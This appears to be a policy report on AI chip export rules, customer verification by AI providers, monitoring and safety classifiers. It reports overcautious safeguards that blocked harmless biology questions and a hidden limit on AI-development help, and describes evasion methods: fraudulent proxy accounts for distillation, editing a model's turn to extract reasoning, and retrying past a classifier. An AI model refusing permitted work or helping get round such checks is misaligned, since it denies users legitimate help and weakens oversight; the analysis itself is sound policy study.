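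The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion and that some chips may have gone to China. If they did, a very large buyer got past both Nvidia's checks and the government's. But these are still suspicions, and the total value of the deals is weak evidence of how many chips left the region.

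Megaspeed has also been building a large data centre in Malaysia, which shows why officials find these cases difficult. A buyer with a real building and real machines looks legitimate to a visiting inspector, but it could still send some chips elsewhere, or keep them all and rent them to Chinese companies. Such rentals were legal before November unless another restriction applied. An inspector might find that chips were missing by counting them, but would need the customer records to discover the rentals.

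### Objections to the rule

The law firm Morrison Foerster expects companies to contest the threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites. An operator with several sites may have to decide whether to keep its Chinese customers on separate equipment. The firm also objects to some of BIS's statements on the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access, calling them "contestable". Operators had BIS's published opinions to rely on, so they have a fair complaint if officials now treat those arrangements as having always been illegal.

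The rule also took effect three days after its release, which made it hard for companies to adapt in time. Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it and its partners worked out how to comply (TechSpot, *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia*, 2026). Some of the customers waiting for those servers presumably had no connection with China. A pause like this is a real drawback, although it may end once companies have procedures in place.

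Southeast Asian countries could lose more. Garekar writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026) that the measures could end the region's data-centre boom. Ang reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026) that Singapore's government said it disapproved of companies that exploit their ties to Singapore to get round other countries' laws. Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) worried about the region's reputation, but the article also presents the rule as a chance to strengthen local oversight.

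Egan and Heim's warning about a complete ban only partly applies to the November rule, because Chinese companies can still rent below the threshold or under a licence. If BIS refuses most applications, large customers will face something close to a ban, and Chinese companies will have more reason to buy Chinese chips. If BIS approves most of them, the rule will work more like the reporting scheme Egan and Heim wanted.

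### Data centres inside the United States

Section 744.24 seems not to cover chips rented inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Moving chips from a warehouse in California to a data centre in Virginia is none of these, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 10,000 of them there without a licence under this section. Other rules might still stop a particular customer, such as a military intelligence agency.

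The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks on that customer. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would go further by letting BIS require a licence for the rental itself, without having to attach the condition to a shipment of chips. BIS would have to write rules under the bill before it restricted any customer. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

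The gap may matter less than it seems, because American courts and inspectors can easily reach chips in Virginia, and the government can order a domestic cloud company to hand over records far more easily than a Malaysian one. But somebody still has to notice the customer, and a cloud company might not if it has no duty to ask who owns that customer.

### From rented chips to finished models

Someone who rents chips needs the skill and data to train a model, or at least a copy of one to run, while someone who queries a finished model needs only an account. A threshold based on the number of chips works much better for vetting renters than for vetting people who query models. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, which a cloud company can hardly overlook, but asking a model how to make a virus more infectious takes less computing than many students use for their homework.

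A very heavy user of a hosted model might come under section 744.24. The rule covers indirect access to computing power and mentions running models as well as training them. If an American AI company served a Chinese company from a data centre in Singapore, and the customer's requests kept the equivalent of 760 H100s busy, BIS could argue that the customer had significant access. Few customers would use that much. OpenAI and Google reportedly supply the Singapore subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, but how much computing power those subsidiaries use isn't public.

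Several of cloud companies' duties could also apply to model providers with little change. A provider could verify who owns a business customer, ask what the customer wants the model for, require resellers to do the same, and repeat the checks when the use changes. It could also share warnings with other providers, since a customer can split harmful work among several models just as a developer can split training among several clouds. Regulators could also have the power to order a provider to close an account, a power the 2024 proposal included for cloud companies.

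The hard part is deciding which customers to check. Egan and Heim could promise a low burden because their threshold left only a few large companies to investigate. Popular AI models have hundreds of millions of users, and a provider can't collect ownership papers from them all. It would need a threshold based on something else, such as access to the model's most dangerous abilities, or the number of requests if the worry is distillation.

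BIS's January 2026 conditions for selling chips to China already include one duty that concerns the model itself. A Chinese company that trains a model on those chips may not let the police or the military use it remotely. No equivalent condition applies to an American company that trains a model on the same chips in the United States.

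## Can a provider tell who is behind an account?

AI providers know very little about most of their users and a good deal about a few. Opening an ordinary account may require only a phone number and a payment method. A company that wants a model built for finding security flaws has to send documents, explain its work and wait for approval. Anyone a provider wants to keep out will look for the weakest of these checks.

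### Phone numbers, locations and passports

OpenAI checks some users' phone numbers by text message, or through WhatsApp in the 12 countries listed in its *Which countries do you support for WhatsApp phone verification?* Passing this check shows only that somebody controls the number. A payment card is slightly better evidence because a bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity, but the cardholder may be paying for someone else.

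Providers also limit where people can use their models. OpenAI publishes a list of supported countries and may suspend the account of anyone who uses its API elsewhere or offers it to people there. But a user's location is poor evidence of who they are. A location check would admit a Chinese laboratory's employee in Canada and block an American customer visiting Beijing.

Anthropic and OpenAI now ask some users for identity documents. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask when a user tries to use certain capabilities, or during a routine check. The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds both.

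A selfie that matches a genuine passport is good evidence of the user's name, but it doesn't show who the user works for. A driving licence usually doesn't show nationality, so a user could pass the check with one without proving theirs. Anthropic needed to know users' nationality when the June 2026 order made it switch off two models.

### Businesses and the people who use their accounts

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that a business seeking verification gives its legal name, address and official documents, and describes its activities or how it wants to use OpenAI's products. It may also have to give a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare this information with official records and screen the business for risks. In OpenAI's identity checks, each person can verify only one account or organisation, so somebody who wants many verified accounts needs a different real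 person for each one.

Anthropic asks for a legal name, address and registration number, and for identity documents from the person applying. Neither company's list of what a business should prepare includes the owners' names, though official documents may show them.

Verifying a business doesn't identify the people who use its account, as the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) about OpenAI's checks. For example, if a verified company builds a homework app on OpenAI's API, the requests come from thousands of pupils whom OpenAI has never checked.

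Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their cloud services, and Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models. A customer that buys a model this way has its account with the cloud company, so the model's developer depends partly on that company's checks. Litan noted that Microsoft's login system can connect to a business's own staff accounts. This helps an honest business keep outsiders out, but it doesn't help Microsoft find out whether the business is honest.

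### Vetted access to hacking capabilities

Providers check most carefully when a customer wants capabilities that could do serious damage. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people who defend computer systems. It began with an automated identity check, and OpenAI later added higher tiers for members who give more evidence that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

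According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals must pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check for trusted access. Since 1 September 2026 they have also had to log in with a passkey tied to a physical device or go back to ordinary access. The passkey protects against a thief taking over a verified member's account, which an ID check can't prevent. It also makes an account harder to share, although a member can still lend someone the device or send requests on their behalf.

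Businesses that apply through OpenAI's Daybreak programme provide extra identification and describe their professional use. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and says the company combines them with safeguards in the model.

OpenAI is strictest about GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and testing exploitable flaws in software. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use the model when it came out on 5 November 2026. According to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6-Cyber*, a customer needs OpenAI's highest tier, Daybreak Red, and then separate approval for this model. The customer's staff must log in through their employer's system and prove their identity in at least two ways.

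That last requirement makes the employer responsible for deciding who gets access and for removing people who leave. OpenAI therefore relies on the employer to know its own staff, much as Feldman and colleagues would rely on universities to vouch for biologists. A dishonest employee at an approved company could still misuse the model, but the company would have a record of who had logged in.

### Who owns the customer

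A genuine company with a genuine director can still belong to somebody the provider wants to exclude. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused companies that are majority-owned from countries where it doesn't offer its products, such as China, wherever those companies operate. Export officials and banks also look at ownership, but they count it differently:

| Test | Whose stakes count | Threshold | What follows |
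|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Owners from unsupported countries | More than half | Anthropic refuses the customer |
| BIS affiliates rule (suspended) | Parties on certain US government lists, added together | Half or more | The exporter must follow the licence rules for the listed owner |
| US banking rules | Each individual owner | A quarter | The bank identifies the owner, plus one person who runs the company |

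BIS's November 2026 chip rule uses a different test again, the place where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters.

The bank's threshold determines whose names it must collect, not which customers it must refuse. If five people each own a fifth of a company, the bank may not have to record any of them as an owner. But if all five were on the relevant lists, an exporter would add their stakes together under the affiliates rule and treat the company as restricted.

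Ownership is harder to calculate through a chain of companies. The research firm Kharon gives an example in which two listed companies own 35 and 15 percent of Company C, which owns half of Company D. The two stakes add up to 50 percent, so Company C is restricted. The exporter then treats Company C as a restricted owner, which makes Company D restricted too. Multiplying the stakes would give the listed companies only 25 percent of Company D, which is below the 50 percent threshold.

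The affiliates rule is based on ownership, not control. If a listed company owns 49 percent of a firm and chooses its managers, the firm isn't automatically restricted, but the exporter has to treat the connection as a red flag. An exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a firm, but can't find out how much, needs a licence. BIS warns that accurate ownership data is hard to get in some countries, so this could apply to many sales.

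None of this is currently in force, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the rule's suspension to 10 January 2027. Kharon reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had linked an extension to talks on a broader deal with China. The law firm Fenwick explains that until the suspension ends, the restrictions on listed parties cover only the names and addresses on the lists. An exporter would still probably break the law by selling to a subsidiary acting as a front for its listed parent.

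Even if the rule were in force, it would do little about hosted models, because it applies to exports and using a model over the internet probably isn't an export. It also wouldn't cover a company just because the Pentagon had blacklisted its parent, since the Pentagon's blacklist isn't one of the lists the rule uses. So OpenAI and Google could probably keep supplying the Singapore subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, unless another restriction applied.

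Anthropic's policy covers far more companies, because the owner doesn't have to be on any list. It will also exclude more companies that are harmless, such as a Swedish car maker with a Chinese majority owner. It may also be harder to apply, because an exporter can start from a published list of names, while Anthropic has to work out who ultimately owns a customer it may know only by a registration number.

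### The 24,000 false accounts

Anthropic's ban on Chinese companies didn't keep them out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training their own models. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

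That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could send that many in a few weeks, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary on their own. But some were used much more heavily. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which means they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

Anthropic traced each campaign to a laboratory with "high confidence", using technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some of the records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't test this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the three laboratories and supports export controls that would hold them back. But a company is well placed to recognise coordinated false accounts on its own service, and the match with staff profiles makes the accusation more credible.

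Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear where standard industry practice begins in such cases. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use on their own models. Whichever side is right about what the laboratories did with the answers, thousands of accounts got past the checks on who was opening them.

Anthropic identified the laboratories from how the accounts behaved, not from what their holders said at sign-up. The figures also include only the accounts Anthropic found. It has since tightened verification for students, security researchers and startups, because those were the routes people had exploited most to open false accounts.

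### Resold access

Anthropic says the laboratories used commercial proxy services, which resell access to Claude and other leading models. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, some through cloud companies, and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, the service replaced it with another. Some of these accounts may be among the 24,000, so adding the two figures could count some accounts twice.

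Criminals can also buy resold access. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. It explained that attackers combine automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

The NCSC didn't estimate how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models. If most used open models, which need no account, better identity checks would have stopped few of the attacks. The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC's findings are therefore good evidence that attackers buy resold access, but weak evidence about how much harm a provider could prevent by cutting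 off the resellers.

### Resellers in police sales and in AI

In sales of AI and in sales to police, the supplier's records may show only the middleman, as IBM's apparently did when Landasoft was the middleman between IBM and the Xinjiang police. A middleman earns money by passing the product on and has no reason to report a customer the supplier would refuse.

But IBM had chosen Landasoft as a partner and could have required it to name its customers. Anthropic can require the same of cloud companies and other authorised resellers by contract, but not of a proxy service that hides from it. Rules for resellers would therefore help with middlemen like Landasoft, which supplied Chinese police, but would do much less about the proxy services that supplied the laboratories.

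False accounts are also much easier to set up and replace than a false business relationship. A contractor that installs police databases needs engineers, a warehouse and years of contacts with officials. If IBM had dropped such a contractor, the police couldn't have replaced it the same day, whereas a proxy service can lose hundreds of accounts and keep operating.

Anthropic could look back through its records and link accounts, even when the requests came through a middleman, while IBM couldn't see whom police searched for with i2. The laboratories still kept the millions of answers they had collected, much as Landasoft kept what it had learned from i2.

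The buyers also behaved differently. Chinese police could name American products in public tenders, while the laboratories hid because Anthropic had a rule against them. Before 2019 the police usually had no rule to evade, so the laboratories' success is better evidence that determined buyers can defeat a check than anything in the record of police sales from that period. But the laboratories had to evade only a company's own policy, and the known penalty was the loss of an account.

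### An illustration of false alarms

Stricter checks at sign-up would catch more false accounts, but they would also block honest users. The numbers below are invented to show how large that problem can get.

Suppose a provider has one million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people or companies it has banned. It runs a check that catches 95 percent of those accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. The check would catch 95 of the banned users' accounts but also flag about 10,000 accounts of innocent users, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts would belong to a banned user.

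Now suppose the provider checks only the 4,000 users who apply for its strongest capabilities, and 40 of these applicants are banned. The same check catches 38 of them and wrongly flags about 40 others, so roughly half of the applicants it flags are banned.

| Who is checked | Banned users among them | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 accounts | 100 | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
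| 4,000 applicants, if banned users are keen to apply | 40 | 38 | about 40 | 49% |
| 4,000 applicants, if banned users apply no more than others | 0.4 on average | 0.4 on average | about 40 | 0.9% |

The last row shows that checking fewer people makes alarms more reliable only if banned users are more common among the applicants, as they probably would be if the capability is useful for attacks. But a smaller group always produces fewer alarms, so staff have time to investigate each one. At half an hour per alarm, the first check would take about 5,000 hours, or three people for a year. The second would take one person about a week.

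A large AI company could afford three employees, but the work grows with the number of users. With the same error rate, a provider with 500 million accounts would have five million false alarms and need about 1,500 people for a year to review them. A provider could run a second, independent check on everyone who fails the first. If the second check had the same error rates, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms in the smaller example to about 100 while still catching 90 of the 100 banned users. In practice the two checks wouldn't be completely independent, since an unusual name or a worn passport could cause errors in both.

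The illustration understates the provider's difficulty because it gives each banned user only one account. If a proxy service tries to open 20,000 accounts and the check stops 95 percent of them, the service still has 1,000. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person helps, because each extra account needs another person with genuine documents, but it has no effect on accounts that never have to verify.

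Checking only applicants also leaves 60 of the 100 banned users with ordinary accounts. That is reasonable if the ordinary model can't do much damage. But checking only applicants wouldn't stop distillation, because the laboratories mostly wanted Claude's coding and reasoning abilities, which ordinary customers also pay for.

### What verification costs users

Users give up some privacy when they verify themselves. Anthropic says it doesn't use identity data for training or marketing, and that Persona holds the images, which Anthropic can view when necessary, for example to review an appeal. But Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy includes templates of users' facial geometry among the data the company can collect. Someone whose facial data is stolen can't replace it as they would a password. Some American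 states, such as Illinois, have special rules for biometric data like this.

Identity checks are riskier for some users than for others. Anthropic will share verification data when the law requires it, so a journalist or dissident who wants to ask a model about their own government may prefer not to submit a passport photo. TechRadar reported that Anthropic's verification plans had already worried users who feared companies would store their data or use it for other purposes.

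People without the right documents can't pass. Both companies refuse photocopies, expired cards, temporary paper IDs and digital IDs on a phone. A refugee with an expired passport would fail, as would someone waiting for a replacement card. OpenAI also accepts documents only from countries and territories on its list. The harm is limited while verification applies to a few features, and OpenAI lets people who fail keep their existing access. It would be much more serious if providers required documents for every account.

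Honest people with valid documents sometimes fail too. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a May 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, a user had failed verification because of a mismatch in a document's language. Another participant explained that the system didn't allow a second attempt and that support staff couldn't reset it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that OpenAI had refused them even though Persona had confirmed their identity, and that Anthropic's programme had accepted them immediately.

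Two forum posts can't show how often this happens, but they show why the right to appeal matters. Anthropic allows several attempts and invites people who still fail to contact its staff. According to OpenAI's current guidance, nobody can manually override a result, although some users may be able to retry or appeal. In the illustration above, the 40 false alarms would be a large problem for the security researchers affected if they had no way to correct them, but a small one if someone corrected them within a day.

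Identity checks are harder for small businesses than for large ones. A bank applying for GPT-6 Cyber already has registration papers, a legal department and a central login system for its staff. A security consultancy with three employees may have to set up a central login system just to apply. Ownership checks are also expensive for small sellers. Fenwick notes that the affiliates rule was difficult for businesses without ready access to information about who owned their customers, and large companies can more easily buy that information.

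Checks based on nationality would put most of the burden on foreigners, including many who live and work in the United States. After the June order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. HSF Kramer also warns that American staff may have access to tools they aren't allowed to share with foreign colleagues. An employer with engineers in New York and Toronto might then have to ask about everyone's citizenship before letting them work on the same project, and some employers would find it easier to leave foreigners off it.

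## Can a provider see and stop harmful use?

Even if a provider is unsure who a customer is, it can monitor what the customer asks a hosted model to do and refuse requests. But it sees only the part of a project that passes through its own model, and it has promised some customers not to store even that part.

### What a provider can observe

By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API use for up to 30 days. These can contain the customer's prompts, the model's responses and the results of automated checks. A provider with such logs can review what an account did last week and look for accounts that seem to be working together.

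Reviewing past requests matters because harmful work can be split into requests that each look harmless. Suppose a surveillance contractor asks for code to download public social media posts on Monday, for help matching usernames to phone numbers on Tuesday, and for a translation of some Uyghur place names on Wednesday. A marketing firm might ask for the first two and a travel agent for the third, but all three from one customer look much more suspicious. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that becomes visible only across many requests.

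The contractor could also split the work among several accounts, which the provider would have to link, or among several providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that banned users increasingly seem to use several companies' models.

### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier store their clients' information. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore offer some of them zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts and answers after processing them. Automated checks can still examine each request as it arrives, but nobody at the provider can review it later.

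Encryption can also prevent a provider's staff from reading stored conversations, if only the customer holds the keys. It doesn't normally hide a request from the computers that run the model, because the model needs readable text to produce an answer.

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models and began keeping their prompts and answers for 30 days. Its staff can't normally read them, but if an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the records stay with the cloud company, which may make it harder to compare them with accounts elsewhere.

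According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many regulated businesses found this policy hard to accept. In response, Anthropic left the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Its automated system searches recent activity there for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen passwords, and sends any warnings to the customer's staff. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta in November 2026. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use the same models with zero retention.

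OpenAI describes its own rival system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer gets the full warning, and OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it is. OpenAI can then act against the account, but its staff don't see the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it.

Both systems suit a bank whose employee has lost a password, but they work much less well when the customer is the abuser. Under Anthropic's system, a warning about a surveillance contractor's work would go to the contractor. OpenAI would be alerted, but it would have to decide, without reading any of the conversations, whether to close the account. So identity checks matter most for the customers whose use the provider can see least. Both companies restrict these arrangements to customers they consider eligible.

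OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate a severe risk, and its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. But it promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, so a contractor could take its work elsewhere. A bank, by contrast, is not allowed to tell customers that it has reported them.

### Requests for surveillance tools

OpenAI publishes reports on accounts it has banned, and some of these cases closely resemble the sales to Chinese police. The table covers four requests from OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) and *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026).

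| Date of report | What users asked for | What the model supplied | What OpenAI could not establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Sales pitches and code repairs for a tool that monitors social media | Both | Whether anyone ran the tool |
| October 2025 | Plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that looks for political, ethnic and religious content | Not stated | Whether a government body used it |
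| October 2025 | A proposal for a system that warns police when certain Uyghurs travel | Not stated | Which technology the user had in mind, and whether anyone used it |
| June 2026 | A concept for a system that collects posts by "key persons" and sends alerts | General advice on storing data, but none on collecting it | Which organisation the users worked for |

The users were often frank about their purposes. The tool in the February 2025 case was supposed to find online calls for protests over human rights in China and pass them to the Chinese authorities. Its promoters had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had already gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. The Uyghur travel system would have compared transport bookings with police records.

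Seagate used the term "key persons" in its 2022 advertisement for hard drives, which shows what its marketing staff knew about their customers when they advertised for more of them. The same term helped OpenAI recognise such customers among its own users, and it closed their accounts. But banning a few chatbot users costs almost nothing, so these cases are weak evidence of how a provider would treat a contractor that spends millions of dollars a year.

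In these case studies, OpenAI explains how it judged who was behind the accounts, but not what first drew its attention to them. In the February 2025 case, the users wrote in Chinese, worked mainland Chinese office hours, and seemed to type their requests by hand. The users in the June 2026 case hid their location and used the vocabulary of China's public security system. Such signs are good evidence of where people are and what kind of work they do, but they seldom identify an employer.

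ChatGPT gave the most practical help in the February 2025 case, when it debugged and modified code that seemed to belong to the monitoring tool. The code relied mainly on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to analyse posts. OpenAI could therefore close the account but not switch off the tool, much as IBM could end its partnership with Landasoft but not disable the software Landasoft had copied from i2.

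OpenAI warns that its October 2025 cases are a limited snapshot and appear to be the work of individuals rather than institutions that had adopted its models. The cases also include only users OpenAI caught, so they can't be used to work out what share of such users it finds.

### An operation that went ahead anyway

Refusing a request doesn't always stop the harmful activity. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The plan included complaints to other politicians from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models.

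OpenAI still learned a great deal. It searched for a hashtag from the progress report and found it on several platforms, in posts that hardly anyone had seen. Other reports the user wanted edited described 300 operators in one province and a fake obituary for a living activist. The broadcaster Voice of America had reported in 2023 that such an obituary was spreading online. OpenAI couldn't check some other claims, such as one that operators had posed as US immigration officials to threaten a dissident.

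The model's refusal did not prevent the campaign, but monitoring produced evidence that researchers and the campaign's targets could use. OpenAI got this evidence because the user carelessly kept bringing internal documents to an American company. A Russian group was similarly careless in a later case. It used OpenAI's models mainly to write reports to a superior, and OpenAI mostly didn't see it create campaign material with them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

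### Classifiers and their errors

A provider usually bans an account after the model has helped the user. To stop a harmful answer before it reaches the user, the provider can use a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to a less capable Claude model, regardless of who the user is.

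Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, and adjusting a classifier to reduce one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A question about that venom could come from a chemist or a poisoner, and a classifier strict enough to block the poisoner would also block the chemist.

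Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". If a user finds a minor trick for getting past the classifier, the trick may then unlock only something in the margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, and has since published several figures on the results:

- Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests it diverted by about 85 percent in testing.
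- After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported way around its cybersecurity safeguards in over 99 percent of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.
- With Fable 5.1, released around the start of September, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

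The last figure partly reflects a change in what Anthropic allows. Anthropic had begun to let Fable look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them, so some of the requests that stopped triggering the classifier were ones it had previously meant to block. The figures also don't include how many dangerous requests get through. For every 1,000 requests the biology classifier used to divert, it now diverts about 150, but a reader can't tell how many of those 150 are mistakes or whether the other 850 include a dangerous one.

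At first, the safeguards wrongly blocked many harmless requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that they lowered Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science questions from 93 percent to 56 percent. Such blocks would seriously hinder a biology student, although the student could still get an answer from the weaker model.

An attacker who keeps trying can get past even a very good classifier. Suppose the classifier stops 99 percent of attempts, and the attacker sends 300 slightly different versions of the same request. If each version independently has a 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The true chance is probably lower because real versions resemble one another. But the attacker also leaves nearly 300 blocked requests, which a provider can easily notice if it keeps records. Anthropic keeps records partly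 for this reason.

Classifiers would probably work less well against police surveillance than against bioweapons, because a request to merge lists of people can look innocent. In the Uyghur travel case, the user revealed the purpose by using the word "Uyghur" in the proposal. A more careful user could have asked for a system to match "passengers" with "records".

### When another model can do the same work

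A provider that refuses a request prevents harm only if the user can't easily get the same help elsewhere. The June order followed a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code.

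Anthropic wanted the government to lift the order, so it stood to benefit from this result. The result also covers only one way around the safeguards, not everything Fable can do. Anthropic says Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. That claim and the result can both be true, because a user who gets past one safeguard doesn't necessarily reach the model's most dangerous abilities.

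Police can replace a hosted model with one they run themselves more easily than a skilled hacker can, because sorting posts by topic, translating them and summarising a person's file don't require the most capable model available. The code in the February 2025 case used a version of Llama small enough to run on a good desktop computer. The user in the Takaichi case claimed that police teams had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines, which OpenAI could not confirm. If they did, no provider could monitor that use or stop it by closing an account.

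Without ChatGPT, a Chinese police force would therefore probably lose little more than some convenience. But it seems to have had some value to them, since some of these users hid their location to use it.

### Where a provider's control still matters

A provider's control over an ability matters only until people can get a similar ability from an open-weight model or a less careful company. Such alternatives are already mostly available for analysing social media posts, and they are also available for finding the kind of software flaws described in the Amazon report.

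A provider's control still matters for the most advanced hacking and biology. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not find anywhere else. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but the assessment led it to block paying customers, so it is unlikely to be mere advertising. If the assessment is right, an attacker whom Anthropic refuses can't get the same help elsewhere for now.

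Nobody can reliably predict how long that will last. Distillation could shorten the time by letting another developer copy an ability and release it without safeguards. To make this harder, Anthropic no longer lets new API accounts edit Claude's side of a conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning. Distillers had used such edits to extract that reasoning. Monitoring for distillation can therefore help a provider control other kinds of misuse for longer.

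Even a short delay can help if people use it well. Software companies can use the strongest models to find and fix flaws, so that an attacker who gets a similar model a year later finds fewer of them. Delay helps people under surveillance much less. A Uyghur exile whose parents still live in Xinjiang, for example, can't use the extra year to remove that vulnerability.

### Monitoring as a form of surveillance

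A provider's software has to search the conversations of many innocent users to find a few harmful ones. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and a government could demand records of those conversations. Anthropic usually deletes records after 30 days for the most capable models it sells to businesses, but it keeps records longer if the law requires it or its system has flagged them.

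The search can also flag the people it is meant to protect. Users in the February 2025 case had ChatGPT translate and analyse announcements of Uyghur rights protests, and the organiser of such a protest might ask for the same translation. If a government ordered the provider to find the organisers, the provider could use the same search to do it.

Some monitoring already leads to police referrals. OpenAI referred over 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for judging that number, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Without figures such as how many conversations OpenAI's staff reviewed and how often the police found a real danger, 200 referrals could be far too many or far too few.

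OpenAI's system of limited warnings would protect privacy better but make investigations harder. The company uncovered the Takaichi campaign by reading a user's progress reports closely enough to search for a hashtag. If OpenAI had received only a category and a severity level, it could have closed the account but would have learned almost nothing about the campaign.

Current practice gives the most privacy to large organisations. A bank can negotiate to keep its conversations in its own storage, encrypted with its own keys, while a dissident with an ordinary account can't. Giving the bank more privacy makes some sense for catching abusers, because the provider knows much more about the bank. But the dissident probably has more to fear from a leak or a government demand for data.

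### Who checks the provider

Most of what the public knows about this monitoring comes from the companies that do it. Anyone can search for a hashtag that OpenAI has published, but outsiders can't read the conversations that led to a ban or look for accounts the company missed.

A provider can also restrict its model without anyone outside knowing, which makes it hard for users to appeal. Anthropic at first limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users when the limits applied. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It later made the limits visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff".

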